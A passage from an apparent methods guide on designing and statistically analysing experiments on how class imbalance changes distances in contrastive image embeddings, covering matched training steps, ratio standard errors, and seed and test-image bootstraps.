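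With a fixed number of passes, reducing the data also reduces the number of training steps. At 500 images per step, 100 passes take 3,000 steps on the full data but about 2,010 on the reduced data. Liu and colleagues kept the number of steps equal by training for more passes on their smaller ImageNet datasets. In this example, that would take about 149 passes, so the encoder would see each B image 49% more often. Matching the total number of images across the compared datasets, as Liu and colleagues did, keeps both steps and passes equal, which is a strong argument for that design.

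Both models should use the same network, training settings and image augmentations, because the effect of imbalance can depend heavily on the training method. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) trained SimCLR on 115,846 ImageNet images and reports a score of 20.82 with equal class sizes and 13.65 with a long-tailed distribution. Liu and colleagues used the same number of images with a different contrastive method, and imbalance lowered their score by less than one percentage point. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but they suggest that borrowing a balanced model from another study is risky.

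Both models should also embed the same test images, which neither was trained on. The balanced model was trained on all 5,000 original images of A, and the other model on only 50 of them. If the researcher measured distances on those images, a difference between the models could come from whether each had been trained on a given image.

### Uncertainty across training runs

Suppose the researcher trains five models of each kind, and D(A,B) has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs for both kinds. Each average then has a standard error of 0.02/√5, or about 0.009. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to the statistics of ratios, advises dividing one average by the other and warns against averaging ratios from individual runs. For separately trained models whose average distance is well above zero, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

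SE = RH × √[(SE₁/D₁)² + (SE₀/D₀)²]

Here D₁ and SE₁ are the average distance and its standard error for the models with few examples of A, and D₀ and SE₀ are those for the balanced models. The resulting standard error is 0.019, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.79. Treating the balanced distance as exact would give 0.015, which is a fifth too small.

The corrected ratio is less certain because the contraction is also an estimate. If D(B,C) varies as much as D(A,B) and independently of it, the interval around 0.94 runs from about 0.88 to 1.00. Five runs of each kind would therefore show that A and B moved closer together, but would barely show that they did so more than other classes. The distances in one model probably rise and fall together, and a correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval to about 0.89 to 0.98. Researchers should report every distance for every run so that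 others can calculate the correlation.

Franz also warns that ratios become erratic when the denominator is close to zero. The within-class baseline is particularly at risk because neural collapse shrinks each class toward a point. If the distance within A is 0.01 in one run and 0.02 in the next, the same D(A,B) gives half the ratio, even though the classes are well separated in both runs.

Random seeds can matter far more than in this example. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 versions of BERT that differed in their starting weights and data order. A measure of gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across them.

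### Uncertainty from test images and small classes

The test images add a second source of variation. Sellam and colleagues account for both sources with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the seeds and the test examples with replacement and recalculates the result. They used it to compare two ways of training BERT on text with swapped pronouns. The difference in gender bias had a p-value of 0.132. Resampling only the seeds lowered it to 0.005 and resampling only the test examples to 0.053, so ignoring either source made the evidence look stronger than it was. For the RH ratio, one would resample the seeds of the two kinds of model independently but give both the same resampled images.

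With few seeds and few images, this bootstrap can instead overestimate the variance. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, show that resampling two factors at once counts the noise specific to each combination three times. If seeds contribute a variance of 4, images 4 and the noise 2, the correct total is 10. Resampling both gives 4 + 4 + 3·2 = 14, while resampling either one alone gives 4 + 2 = 6. Their correction doubles the sum of the two separate results and subtracts the joint one, which gives 2(6 + 6) − 14 = 10.

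A small class needs particular care because pairs of images are not independent. Fifty test images of A and 1,000 of B form 50,000 pairs, but one unusual image of A affects 1,000 of them. Suppose the average distance to B has a standard deviation of 0.10 across the images of A. The standard error from the 50 images is then at least 0.014. Treating the pairs as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across pairs, would give 0.0007. Schütt and colleagues therefore resample items rather than pairs. They also exclude any pair made up of an item and its own copy, because its distance is zero by definition.

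Results also vary with which few training images are chosen. Liu and colleagues kept each reduced dataset fixed once they had drawn it, so changing the seed does not capture this variation. Drawing a new set of 50 images for every run would include it in the interval.

Within-class distances need a correction for small classes even before any resampling. The formula in *Equilibrium contrastive learning for imbalanced image classification* (2026) divides by the square of the class size, which includes each image's zero distance to itself. With n images, this multiplies the average by (n − 1)/n. If the researcher had only ten images of A for the second model but thousands for the balanced one, the distance within A would be 0.216 instead of 0.24. The within-class comparison would then rise from 2.00 to 2.08, and a slight collapse would look like a slight improvement.
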